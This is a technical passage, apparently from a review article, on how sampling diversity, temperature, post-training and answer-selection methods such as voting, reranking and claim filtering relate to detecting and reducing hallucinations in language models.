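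Liu attributes the damage to preference training, while Parikh finds that supervised fine-tuning has the largest effect. In OLMo 2, the two stages did about equal damage. These findings probably differ because the studies used different measures as well as different models. A base model may continue a question with more questions or unrelated text, so part of the change during supervised fine-tuning is the model learning to answer.

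To avoid that problem, Parikh looked directly at the probabilities that models gave to about six popular answers per category. The base models ranked the most popular one first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest OLMo model, supervised fine-tuning left that share at 68% but increased the probability of the favourite, exaggerating an existing preference.

Jang and colleagues offer the clearest evidence that instruction training itself is a cause. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after training and added different amounts of it to the base model. With the full difference, OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning was 0.317 from the target. Adding 125% of the difference increased the distance to 0.410. Further training without instructions had no such effect, as a version of Qwen2.5 trained on trillions of extra tokens, largely code,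 sampled about as well as its base model.

None of this evidence measures how many errors post-training makes self-consistent. To measure that, a study would have to take questions that a model gets wrong both before and after post-training and compare how often each version repeats one answer across its samples.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for its distribution of answers. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling, in which the prompt requests several answers in one output, each with a probability. Liu cites their finding that this recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity without retraining. On the Pew questions, Jang and colleagues found no significant difference between verbalized sampling and their own request for a distribution.

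Zhang and colleagues also report that their method did not reduce factual accuracy, which addresses the reasonable worry that asking for unusual answers will produce false ones. This result doesn't show whether the model states lower probabilities for answers that are wrong. A model could get 40% of questions right under either prompt and still give most of its false answers a probability of 0.95.

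In the SimpleQA results in the previous section, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one of the five models whose stated confidence was closer to its accuracy than its answer frequency was. Asking a model how confident it is could therefore help with some models whose samples repeat. In the earlier maths experiment, however, asking for a list made the working more varied but did not produce more distinct final answers.

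Current evidence supports using verbalized sampling to recover variety. Whether it also recovers uncertainty about facts seems to depend on the model, and a developer would need to test the model on questions with known answers to find out.

Asking for something unusual is less effective, even at increasing variety. When Parikh asked 44 models for "an unusual fruit", they named 12 different fruits instead of four, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

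### Fine-tuning for diversity

Li and colleagues tried to make errors easier to detect by changing the model. In their first method, they trained it on several wordings of each right answer. In their second, they used preference training to reward a varied list of such wordings over a repetitive one. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy then had these AUROC scores:

| Training | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open | Accuracy on TriviaQA |
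|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.778 | 0.705 | 0.676 | 69.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.745 | 55.5% |
| Fine-tuning on varied wordings | 0.807 | 0.749 | 0.711 | 60.8% |
| Preference for varied lists | 0.816 | 0.759 | 0.746 | 69.5% |

After fine-tuning on examples that varied only in wording, the model's wrong answers varied more in meaning. Li and colleagues set a threshold that 80% of right answers pass, then measured the share of hallucinations that also passed. On NQ-Open, 33.7% of hallucinations passed before fine-tuning and 19.0% afterwards. On SQuAD, the share fell from 30.3% to 22.4%. This is evidence that the method recovers some uncertainty about facts, because adding random variation everywhere would have made right answers look just as doubtful.

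The gains are modest, and diversity doesn't explain all of them. With Qwen2.5, ordinary fine-tuning raised the detection score on TriviaQA from 0.732 to 0.803, and the two diversity methods combined raised it to 0.839. Fine-tuning also made Llama less accurate on TriviaQA, and better detection doesn't make up for that. Across three models and three datasets, the preference method improved detection in eight of nine cases and never lowered accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

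Skobelev and colleagues instead tried to match the variety of human answers. They measured the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. For the three founding years, this chance is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 0.345. On three large opinion surveys, three of their four models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After training on roughly 3,000 human responses, all four models came within 10% of the human rate on every survey.

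They also fine-tuned the models on human solutions to programming problems. Before this fine-tuning, two models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, and the other two wrote more varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level of variety. The output of post-trained models is therefore not always less varied than people's, even at the small sizes tested (2 to 4 billion parameters).

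This method recovers only variety, which suits a simulated survey, where the aim is to reproduce a population's answers. When a question has one right answer, such as a founding year, how much people disagree about it is weak evidence of whether a particular model can answer correctly.

### Rewording the question

If the same prompt always gets the same answer, changing the prompt may reveal others. For the survey questions, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the personal description in the prompt. The distance between the model's answers and the real results fell from 0.46 to 0.36 without extra computation. Changing the spacing and punctuation did not reduce it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real one, so the extra variation was not just noise.

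That result again concerns the variety of opinions. Rewording a factual question helps if the false answer depends on the phrasing, but a model that has learned a misconception will probably repeat it however the question is worded.

Asking related questions tests a model's answers more thoroughly than repeating the same question. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%, so perfect agreement across samples had not shown that the model would still answer correctly when given misleading context.

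To identify the more robust answers, Xu and colleagues asked about eight related facts per question. Their score multiplies how often the main question is answered correctly by the geometric mean of the same frequency for the related questions. For example, if the frequency is 1.0 for the main question and 0.9 and 0.4 for two related ones, the score is 1.0 × √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. In one set of tests with misleading speakers, accuracy fell by 17.6 percentage points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the 35% with the lowest.

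The experiment included only answers that were initially right, so it measured resistance to pressure, not error detection. Computing the score also requires the right answers to the related questions, which a user rarely has. Looking for contradictions would be simpler. For example, a model that always gives 1989 as a firm's founding year might also say that the firm celebrated its tenth anniversary in 2004, in which case one of the two statements must be false.

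### Token probabilities and internal states

The remaining option is to measure uncertainty within a single answer. Liu averaged the entropy of the next-token distribution over each answer. On questions where all ten samples formed one group, this average had an AUROC of 0.603, while semantic entropy could not exceed 0.5. Preference training had reduced token entropy in the Zephyr models without removing it. The average was 1.18 for the base model and 0.78 at the end of training.

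So some information about errors remains when the samples agree, but 0.603 is a weak signal, and token entropy reflects choices of wording as well as uncertainty about facts. On school maths problems, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.724, while answer length alone scored 0.849, probably because harder problems lead to longer solutions.

In Tan and colleagues' table, classifiers trained on internal states did best at detecting self-consistent errors. These classifiers recover information about whether an answer is right, which is closer to uncertainty about facts than a measure of variety among samples alone. They scored lower when trained on a different dataset, which suggests that part of what they learn is specific to the training questions.

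Tan and colleagues improved the classifier by adding the internal states of a second model as it read the answer, since different models seldom repeat the same error. Scores on self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. In a test on answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen's own states scored 0.825, those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. Most of the gain came from the larger model, which may have known more of the answers. Both versions of the classifier need graded answers for training. They also need access to internal states, so they work with downloadable models but not with most commercial chat services.

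## Whether more diverse decoding changes the accuracy of each output

The methods described so far use a set of candidates to detect errors. Asking for varied candidates may also change how likely each one is to be true.

### A perfectly calibrated model

Suppose the model in the company example is perfectly calibrated, so that over many such companies the three years are right 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. Greedy decoding always returns the first year, so its accuracy is 40%. A random sample returns the first year 40% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases. The same holds for the other two years at 35% and 25%, so the overall accuracy of random sampling is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%. A list of all three years always contains the right one, but two-thirds of its entries are false.

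| What the model returns | Share of outputs that are right | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 40% | 40% |
| Ten samples, temperature 0.5 | 35.5% | 96% |
| Ten samples, temperature 1 | 34.5% | 98% |
| Ten samples, temperature 2 | 33.9% | 98% |
| List of all three years | 33.3% | 100% |

More diverse decoding makes each output slightly less accurate on average, but it makes the set of outputs far more likely to include the correct answer. If the top answer has probability p, greedy decoding is right with probability p, and a sample at temperature 1 is right with probability at least p². The loss in accuracy is therefore at most p − p², which peaks at 25 percentage points when p is 0.5 and falls to about 2 points when p is 0.98.

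If a model is not calibrated, sampling can be more accurate than greedy decoding. Suppose the model assigns a 25% probability to 1994 as the year a company opened, but ranks another year higher. If 1994 is correct, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while about a quarter of the samples are right. A model that often ranks a popular misconception first could therefore be more accurate on average when sampled.

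### Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling in 2022

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, had models continue 16,000 prompts and checked the results against Wikipedia. One measure was the share of named entities, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant article. The other was the share of continuations that Wikipedia sentences entailed. With prompts that were themselves true, the results for two model sizes were:

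| Parameters | Decoding | Unsupported entities | Entailed continuations | Diversity | Repetitive endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 530 billion | Greedy | 20.9% | 31.9% | 0.08 | 15.9% |
| 530 billion | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 33.3% | 11.8% | 0.90 | 0.1% |
| 1.3 billion | Greedy | 39.9% | 12.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| 1.3 billion | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 1.3 billion | Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 10.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |

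Greedy decoding was more factual at all five model sizes tested, but part of its lead may come from making fewer distinct claims. In one example, the greedy output repeatedly gave the same estimate of lung cancer diagnoses, and a text that repeats one true sentence scores well on both measures.

Factual-nucleus sampling, in the last row, was Lee and colleagues' own rule. They suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow a full stop, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is", few words make the sentence true. The rule therefore shrinks the nucleus as the sentence goes on:

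p_t = max{ω, p × λ^(t−1)}

In this formula, t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the decay rate, and ω is a floor that keeps some variety. The value resets to p at the start of each sentence. With p and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, as in the table, the nucleus covers 0.9 of the probability at the first token, 0.53 at the sixth and 0.3 from the twelfth on.

At the same level of diversity, this rule produced more factual text than ordinary nucleus sampling with a lower p, so the timing of the randomness matters as well as the amount. But the rule removes alternatives at the points where facts tend to appear. If the founding year is the sixth token, 1994 is excluded. If it is the twelfth, every candidate that reaches that point gives 1989. The candidates may then cover different topics without revealing the model's uncertainty about the date.

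These were pretrained models without instruction training. Even with these models, *REAL Sampling* (2024) found that its own sampling method could be slightly more factual than greedy decoding.

### Temperature and accuracy in newer models

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) report the largest recent effect in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. They asked five models short factual questions ten times at each temperature from 0.2 to 2.0. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as temperature rose, and the smaller Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases. However, the test included only questions that the model had answered correctly at temperature 0, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall.

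In the company example, looking only at the cases that greedy decoding gets right exaggerates the loss of accuracy. Among those cases, sampling at temperature 1 seems to lower accuracy from 100% to 40%. Among the excluded cases, which greedy decoding gets wrong, accuracy rises from 0% to 31%. Over all the cases, it falls only from 40% to 34.5%.

In tests without this selection, accuracy changes little between temperatures 0 and 1. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions on which reputable sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Models had to answer from memory and give every value they knew. In four open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, the share of answers with both values differed by less than half a percentage point between the two temperatures. The share of failed answers, which contained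 an incorrect value or neither of the documented ones, was 0.4 to 1.4 points lower at temperature 0 in three models and 0.9 points higher in the fourth.

Sampling therefore didn't lead single answers to include the second account, although there was room to improve, since even the strongest of 32 models gave both accounts on only 52% of questions. Pan and colleagues did not test whether several samples together would cover both accounts.

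When models answer from supplied documents, the effect is also small and its direction varies. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, a study from the company Kamiwaza AI, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Some questions were about people or things the documents never mentioned, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, but one of the higher temperatures gave the least fabrication in 53%.

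Roig compared a temperature of zero with three higher settings, and one of the higher settings had the least hallucination 53% of the time. Roig concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models, but doesn't account for having tested three higher settings against one. If temperature made no difference, a higher setting would do best about 75% of the time by chance. The 53% is more consistent with models differing in whether randomness helps them. With documents of 32,000 tokens, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 points, while the gap between the best and worst models was over 70.

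The clearest drawback of greedy decoding in that study was endless repetition. When given 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B kept generating text until the software cut it off in 14% of responses at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, the model keeps repeating itself.

Two smaller tests had similar results. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models' scores moved by no more than 0.02 across the same range of temperatures, but an older model, Falcon-7B, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one dataset. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano's rewrites of personal documents averaged 2.5 detected errors each at temperature 0 and 1.8 at temperature 1, a difference well within the noise.

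The narrowing described in the previous section probably explains part of this stability. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.98, nearly all its samples at temperature 1 match the greedy output, whether that output is true or false.

### Why higher temperatures let in errors

Raising the temperature enough to restore variety reduces accuracy more. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines validity as the total probability of acceptable outputs, and diversity as e^H divided by the number of acceptable outputs, where H is the entropy over those outputs alone. If all three founding years are acceptable because the firm is fictional, probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give a diversity of 0.98, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.37.

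Across 14 models, researchers found two obstacles to making outputs both diverse and valid. First, the probability distribution has a sharp peak over a few tokens and a long tail of thousands. A higher temperature moves probability from the peak into the tail, where much of it lands on invalid tokens. Second, when models wrote stories, valid and invalid tokens were mixed in the probability ranking, so no cutoff could keep all the valid ones and drop the rest.

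The losses multiply over a text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove this for an idealized model in which valid tokens rank first and each token's probability is a constant fraction of the one ranked above it. If m positions have more than one valid choice, the highest possible diversity approaches 2^−m as validity approaches 100%. With ten such positions, this limit is about one thousandth.

Their tasks were open-ended, such as telling a story or naming a random US state, so the results don't measure factual error. Ordering is arguably a worse problem for factual questions, because a model asked for a date it hasn't learned may rank several wrong years above the right one.

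### Steering away from uncertainty

Another approach is to avoid the points where the model is unsure. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, by Xiao and Wang, linked uncertainty to hallucination in descriptions of tables. People judged 99% of the low-uncertainty descriptions faithful to the table, compared with 79% at medium and 41% at high uncertainty. In image captions, the share of verbs that didn't fit the picture also rose with uncertainty, in one model from 3% at the lowest level to 44% at the highest.

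Their uncertainty-aware beam search ranks each partial text by

log p(y | x) − λ u(y | x)

where u is the accumulated uncertainty and λ sets the penalty. To separate missing knowledge from ordinary variation, they trained five copies of each model. They subtracted the average entropy of the copies from the entropy of their averaged prediction. If three copies each give 0.98 to a different word, each copy's entropy is only 0.11, but the average is an even three-way split with an entropy of 1.10. The difference of 0.99 is epistemic uncertainty.

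With the strongest penalty on epistemic uncertainty, the rate of hallucinated objects in one model's captions fell from 5.5% to 3.6%. The number of objects mentioned also fell, from 7,328 to 6,493. If the rates are percentages of all objects mentioned, the penalty removed about 170 false objects and 670 true ones. Penalizing aleatoric uncertainty was worse, since at the highest setting 28% of the captions were generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for".

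In descriptions of tables, a moderate penalty raised the share that were faithful from 79% to 84%, but a stronger one brought it back to 80%. With 100 descriptions per setting, these differences could be due to chance. The loss of content was clearer, with the share of descriptions that covered less than the human reference rising from 34% to 52%. One sentence about the sailor Thomas Barrows lost its correct references to the Virgin Islands and the 2008 Olympics and kept only a score of 164.

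This remedy suppresses the options that generating many candidates is supposed to show the reader. In the company example, the search would favour a sentence with no founding year, which is a reasonable choice for a caption but a poor answer for a user who asked for the date.

Diverse beam search does the opposite, accepting less probable outputs in order to include alternatives. A 2023 survey nevertheless described it as an attempt to reduce hallucination, a description that the original paper by Vijayakumar and colleagues doesn't support. They tested captions, translations and questions about images, and measured how varied the outputs were and how close the best one came to a human reference. The best output can improve while more of the others are false, as in the lattice of guessed founding years.

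### Breadth and hallucination in theory

Theorists have asked whether variety and truth conflict even for an ideal learner. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) introduced a model in which a language is an infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one language from a known, possibly infinite list and reveals its strings one by one, so that each eventually appears. After each example, the algorithm must output a string it hasn't seen, and any string outside the chosen language counts as a hallucination. The algorithm succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

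Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can succeed for every such list, even though for many lists no algorithm can work out which language the opponent picked. But their algorithm avoids errors by restricting its output to ever narrower sets, so it may generate almost none of the language.

A small example shows why. Suppose the language is either all the whole numbers or all of them except one. An algorithm that always outputs one more than the largest number it has seen will stop making mistakes once it has seen a number larger than the missing one. Now suppose the algorithm must also have breadth, meaning that its possible outputs must eventually be exactly the valid numbers it hasn't seen. The opponent withholds 7 and reveals other numbers until the algorithm rules 7 out, then reveals 7 and does the same with the next unseen number. If the algorithm never rules out one of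 the withheld numbers, that number may be the missing one, and the algorithm hallucinates. If it eventually rules out each withheld number, the language is all the whole numbers, and the algorithm never stops wrongly ruling out valid ones.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, proved a general version for examples drawn at random. If no algorithm can identify the languages on a list, then no generator that writes one token at a time can achieve both validity and full breadth. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) independently reached similar negative results.

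Validity and breadth conflict less if an algorithm only has to generate part of the language. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, showed that an algorithm can stay valid and still generate a positive fraction of the language. A later algorithm guarantees one half, which is the best possible because the opponent's examples may use up the other half. Tolerating errors does not always increase breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, constructed a collection of languages for which an algorithm can stay valid while generating a vanishing fraction of the language, and no amount of hallucination lets it do better. That collection is uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include every language in it.

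These theorems are of little use for judging the accuracy of ten samples from a chatbot, because they concern which outputs are possible, and a user cares how often false ones occur. Softmax gives every token some probability, so a model sampled without a cutoff has full breadth by this definition, and it counts as hallucinating even if only one output in a billion is false. The theorems therefore can't be used to predict whether a temperature of 1 produces more errors than 0.5. Breadth is also useful only when a question has many valid answers, unlike a question about the year a company was founded.

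The most practical result is an exception that Kalavasis and colleagues proved: an algorithm can have both validity and breadth for every list if it also sees examples of strings outside the language. They suggest that post-training feedback about what not to say could reduce hallucination while limiting the loss of variety. Current preference training often narrows a model's output, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that some algorithm can use negative examples this way.

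## Choosing one answer from many candidates

Generating several candidates can improve the final answer even if they are no more accurate on average than a greedy output, as long as there is a way to pick out a good one. Coverage is the share of questions for which at least one candidate is right, and selection accuracy is the share for which the system returns a right one. For the calibrated model in the previous section, ten samples at temperature 1 include the right founding year 98% of the time, but a system that returns one of them at random is right only 34.5% of the time.

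Generating more candidates is an easy way to raise the chance that at least one is correct. If a model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.01, a thousand samples will almost certainly include it. Recognizing the right answer among them is harder. Programmers can run code against tests, and proof-checking software can confirm a formal proof. Where no such check exists, a system has to choose by comparing the candidates with one another, scoring them with a separate model, or asking other models the same question.

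### Voting on reasoning

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a majority vote over reasoning paths. The prompt contains worked examples, so the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The software samples many solutions, ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer:

argmax_a Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

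Here aᵢ is the final answer of sample i, and the term 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise.

When the whole answer is one token, greedy decoding and a majority vote over many samples give the same result, because both return the most probable token. They can differ when the model reasons first, since many solutions may lead to the same answer. Suppose the most probable solution has a probability of 0.05 and ends in 14, while a hundred less probable solutions end in 18 and have a combined probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding may produce the most probable solution and answer 14, but a vote over many samples returns 18.

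Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples per question. With PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | Greedy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| AQuA, multiple-choice algebra | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no reasoning | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| CommonsenseQA, multiple choice | 79.0% | 80.7% |

They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole solution. With an adjustment for length, this scored 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as counting votes equally, because the model gave nearly all its solutions similar probabilities. Agreement between solutions therefore helped identify correct answers in a way that the probability of a single solution did not. In the detection benchmark described earlier, however, the probability of one answer did better than semantic entropy on ordinary question answering.

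### Picking the most typical text

Voting works only if answers can match, and two translations or summaries seldom do. Minimum Bayes risk decoding replaces matching with similarity. From a candidate set C of n outputs, it returns

ŷ = argmax_{y ∈ C} (1/n) Σⱼ u(y, yⱼ)

where u(y, yⱼ) measures how good y would be if yⱼ were the ideal output. "Risk" means expected loss, so the candidate with the highest average usefulness has the lowest risk. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, the rule becomes a majority vote.

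Suppose three candidates say that a firm opened in Cardiff in 1994, in Swansea in 1994, and in Cardiff in 1989. If u is the share of the two details that match, the first candidate averages (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.67, across all three candidates, including itself. The others average 0.50. The rule returns the first, although no two candidates are the same. It picks the candidate with the lowest dissimilarity, which Fadeeva and colleagues used to measure uncertainty.

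The rule returns the chosen candidate unchanged, including any errors in it. It also favours content that most of the candidates share, so a candidate is more likely to be chosen if it repeats a falsehood that appears in most of them.

### Reranking translations

A separate scorer can use information that the other candidates don't provide, such as the original sentence in a translation task. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, studied a method that flags a suspicious translation, generates alternatives and keeps the one with the best score. A hallucinated translation might, for example, praise the friendly staff when the original sentence praises the view from a window.

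One study compared ways of generating ten candidate translations for each of 600 German sentences. The original translations of these sentences ranged from correct to completely unrelated to the source. The methods included beam search, sampling, nucleus sampling, two kinds of diverse beam search, and Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random part of the network, and developers normally use it only during training. Leaving it on during translation makes each run use a slightly different version of the model.

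Running ordinary beam search ten times with dropout clearly gave the best results, ahead of the methods designed to produce variety. Dale and colleagues point out that the variation between candidates then comes from the model's uncertainty instead of a change to the decoding rule. Each run still searches for a probable translation. Translation quality was still rising as the number of candidates reached ten.

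The best scorer was LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages as numbers, so that a sentence and its translation should have similar values. Three people checked the results for 200 sentences, 55% of which had originally received hallucinated translations. Reranking with each of the three scorers in this check cut the hallucination rate by a factor of 2.5 to 3. LaBSE raised the share of correct translations from 20% to 56%. A scorer that measures how strongly the translation depends on the source raised it to 49% without needing an outside model.

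This is strong evidence that selection can remove severe hallucinations, but the sentences were chosen because so many of their translations had failed. The full dataset had 323 hallucinations among 3,415 translations, which were picked from a pool of 1.8 million because at least one detector had flagged them. The effect on everyday translation therefore depends on how well a detector finds the rare failures. LaBSE also missed most of the smaller errors, so it might reject a translation about the wrong subject but keep one with the wrong year.

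### Combining long texts claim by claim

Choosing one of five generated biographies means accepting its false claims along with its true ones. Atomic Self-Consistency, a method summarized in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025), splits several samples into individual facts, groups matching facts, and treats a larger group as better evidence that a fact is true.

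Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025), in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, use a second model more sparingly. Their method has four steps:

1. Align. An algorithm developed for comparing biological sequences lines up the words of five responses and finds the passages that all five share.
2. Group. A second model compares the text between those passages and groups versions with the same meaning.
3. Filter. The software keeps each piece of text that appears in at least a chosen share of the responses. With five responses, a threshold of 0.5 means three.
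4. Repair. The second model corrects the grammar of the combined text, or declines to answer if too little is left.

The first two steps produce something like the lattice described earlier, except that each branch records how many responses contain it. If two of five biographies say a firm was founded in 1989, two say 1999 and one says 1994, a threshold of 0.5 removes the year, along with any sign that the model was unsure.

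Ghosh and colleagues tested this on questions with false premises and on requests for references to support false scientific claims, where the right response is to decline. The rates of hallucination were:

| Method | False premises, Qwen2.5 72B | False premises, Llama 3.3 70B | References, Qwen2.5 72B | References, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Minimum Bayes risk | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
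| Asking a model to write the consensus | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Claims in at least three of five responses | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding barely helped in three of the four columns. Filtering helped a lot, mainly because the system declined more often. Qwen answered 76% of the requests for references on average, and the filtered version answered 11%. Invented references probably vary between samples, so few appear in three out of five. With Llama, the filtered system still answered 27% of the questions with false premises.

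Filtering biographies makes them more accurate but less complete. On 25 people, the method averaged 19.0 true and 8.6 false claims, compared with 27.3 and 20.8 for a rival method that breaks every response into claims. It also used only 18% as much text from the second model. When the system declined to write a biography, the original responses had usually been poor. With Qwen and a threshold of 0.3, an average of 31% of the claims in those responses were true, compared with 68% across all responses.

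Combining claims can also introduce errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used a model to merge separate claims into one text and inspected 20 outputs that contained errors. In five, the merging had added a false statement. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026) notes that counting claims has the same weaknesses as using agreement to detect errors, since samples may share a misconception or leave out a true fact.

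### When more votes make the answer worse

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that with enough independent samples for one question, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

Suppose the company in the earlier example opened in 1999, to which the model gives a probability of 0.35, while the false years 1989 and 1994 have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.25. The chances are then approximately:

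| Samples | At least one is right | The vote returns the right year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 28% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 3% |

Over many questions, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is right. For the calibrated model, that share is 40%. Greedy decoding is also 40% accurate, so voting has no advantage over it on short answers of this kind.

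Voting improves accuracy on reasoning problems, but the gains level off as samples are added. Bay and Yearick analysed published samples from two small Llama models. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 10,000 samples per GSM8K problem, coverage was essentially 100%, but voting reached only 87%. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, they used 256 samples for each of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Coverage was 88%, while accuracy rose from 27% with a single sample to 45% with voting over about 64 samples, then levelled off.

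The right answer had more than half the probability on only 20% of those MATH problems. On another 25%, it was still the most likely answer with less than half, because the rest of the probability was spread over many different wrong answers. Voting therefore works well when a model's wrong answers can differ widely from each other.

Bay and Yearick also calculate an effective number of samples, but this concerns estimating a model's accuracy on a benchmark, not choosing an answer. For n attempts per problem it is

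n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, measured across the benchmark. It is positive because some problems are easier than others. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so ten attempts per problem were worth 1.9 independent ones and ten thousand were worth 2.1. A tester who wants a more precise estimate of accuracy should add problems instead of samples. The formula doesn't limit voting on a single problem, for which the attempts are independent.

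### Voting on factual questions

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether voting makes answers more truthful when they can't be checked. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and 335 questions: 100 on facts, 100 on common sense, 100 about events after the models' training, and 35 at expert level from Humanity's Last Exam. All had yes-or-no or true-or-false answers. Each model answered each question 25 times at a temperature of 0.7 and 25 times at 1.0.

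They compared five voting rules:

- the majority vote;
- the answer with the highest stated confidence;
- votes weighted by stated confidence;
- votes weighted by how popular the model expects an answer to be;
- the "surprisingly popular" answer, which gets more votes than predicted.

The last rule is designed for crowds in which a minority knows better. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, more than the 80% who choose it, so the rule rejects it. The rule works only if a minority knows the answer and foresees the majority's mistake.

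None of the rules improved accuracy consistently. On factual questions at temperature 1, the majority vote beat the average single response by six percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B and by two for Qwen3-32B, but made almost no difference for the other three models. On future events, the majority vote scored between 45% and 54%, no better than guessing. On the expert questions, the surprisingly popular answer was usually wrong, and the opposite answer was correct 80% of the time.

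On the commonsense questions, GPT-OSS-20B's majority vote scored 39%, compared with 63% for its average response. This is weak evidence that voting is harmful, because the two figures may come from different sets of responses. A vote can fall that far below the average only if the samples are nearly evenly split on many questions, and the winner should then often change from one set of 25 samples to another. But it changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases.

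Across all the questions, changing the temperature changed the leading answer in 2.9% of cases. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that extra samples differ in wording rather than in hypothesis. But a low rate is unsurprising, because temperature never changes the order of the token probabilities. It therefore can't change the most probable answer when that answer is one token, although it can when the model reasons first.

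The MATH results suggest that voting helps more when wrong samples can split among many answers, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting. With only two options, all the wrong samples agree, and the right answer needs more than half the votes. Their test therefore leaves out the situation in which voting has been most useful. It also included only open models and a small expert set. Still, it is good evidence that voting can't supply knowledge a model lacks. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be the same study under a later title, suggests using agreement to decide which questions need a search, a tool or a person.

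### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a quantity, the median of several guesses can be better than the most common one. If the guesses are 60, 80, 100, 120 and 9,000, the median is 100 and the mean is 1,872, while a vote is a five-way tie. In *Probing LLM World Models*, Chuang, Narendran and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to estimate quantities such as how many marbles fill a measuring cup. They drew 30 samples per question and measured the error as a fraction of the true number.

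On 15 questions about filling containers, average errors for four of the models were:

| Model | Median | Majority vote | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B | 0.49 | 1.40 | 29.16 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.81 | 0.94 | 2.80 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.73 | 16.82 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

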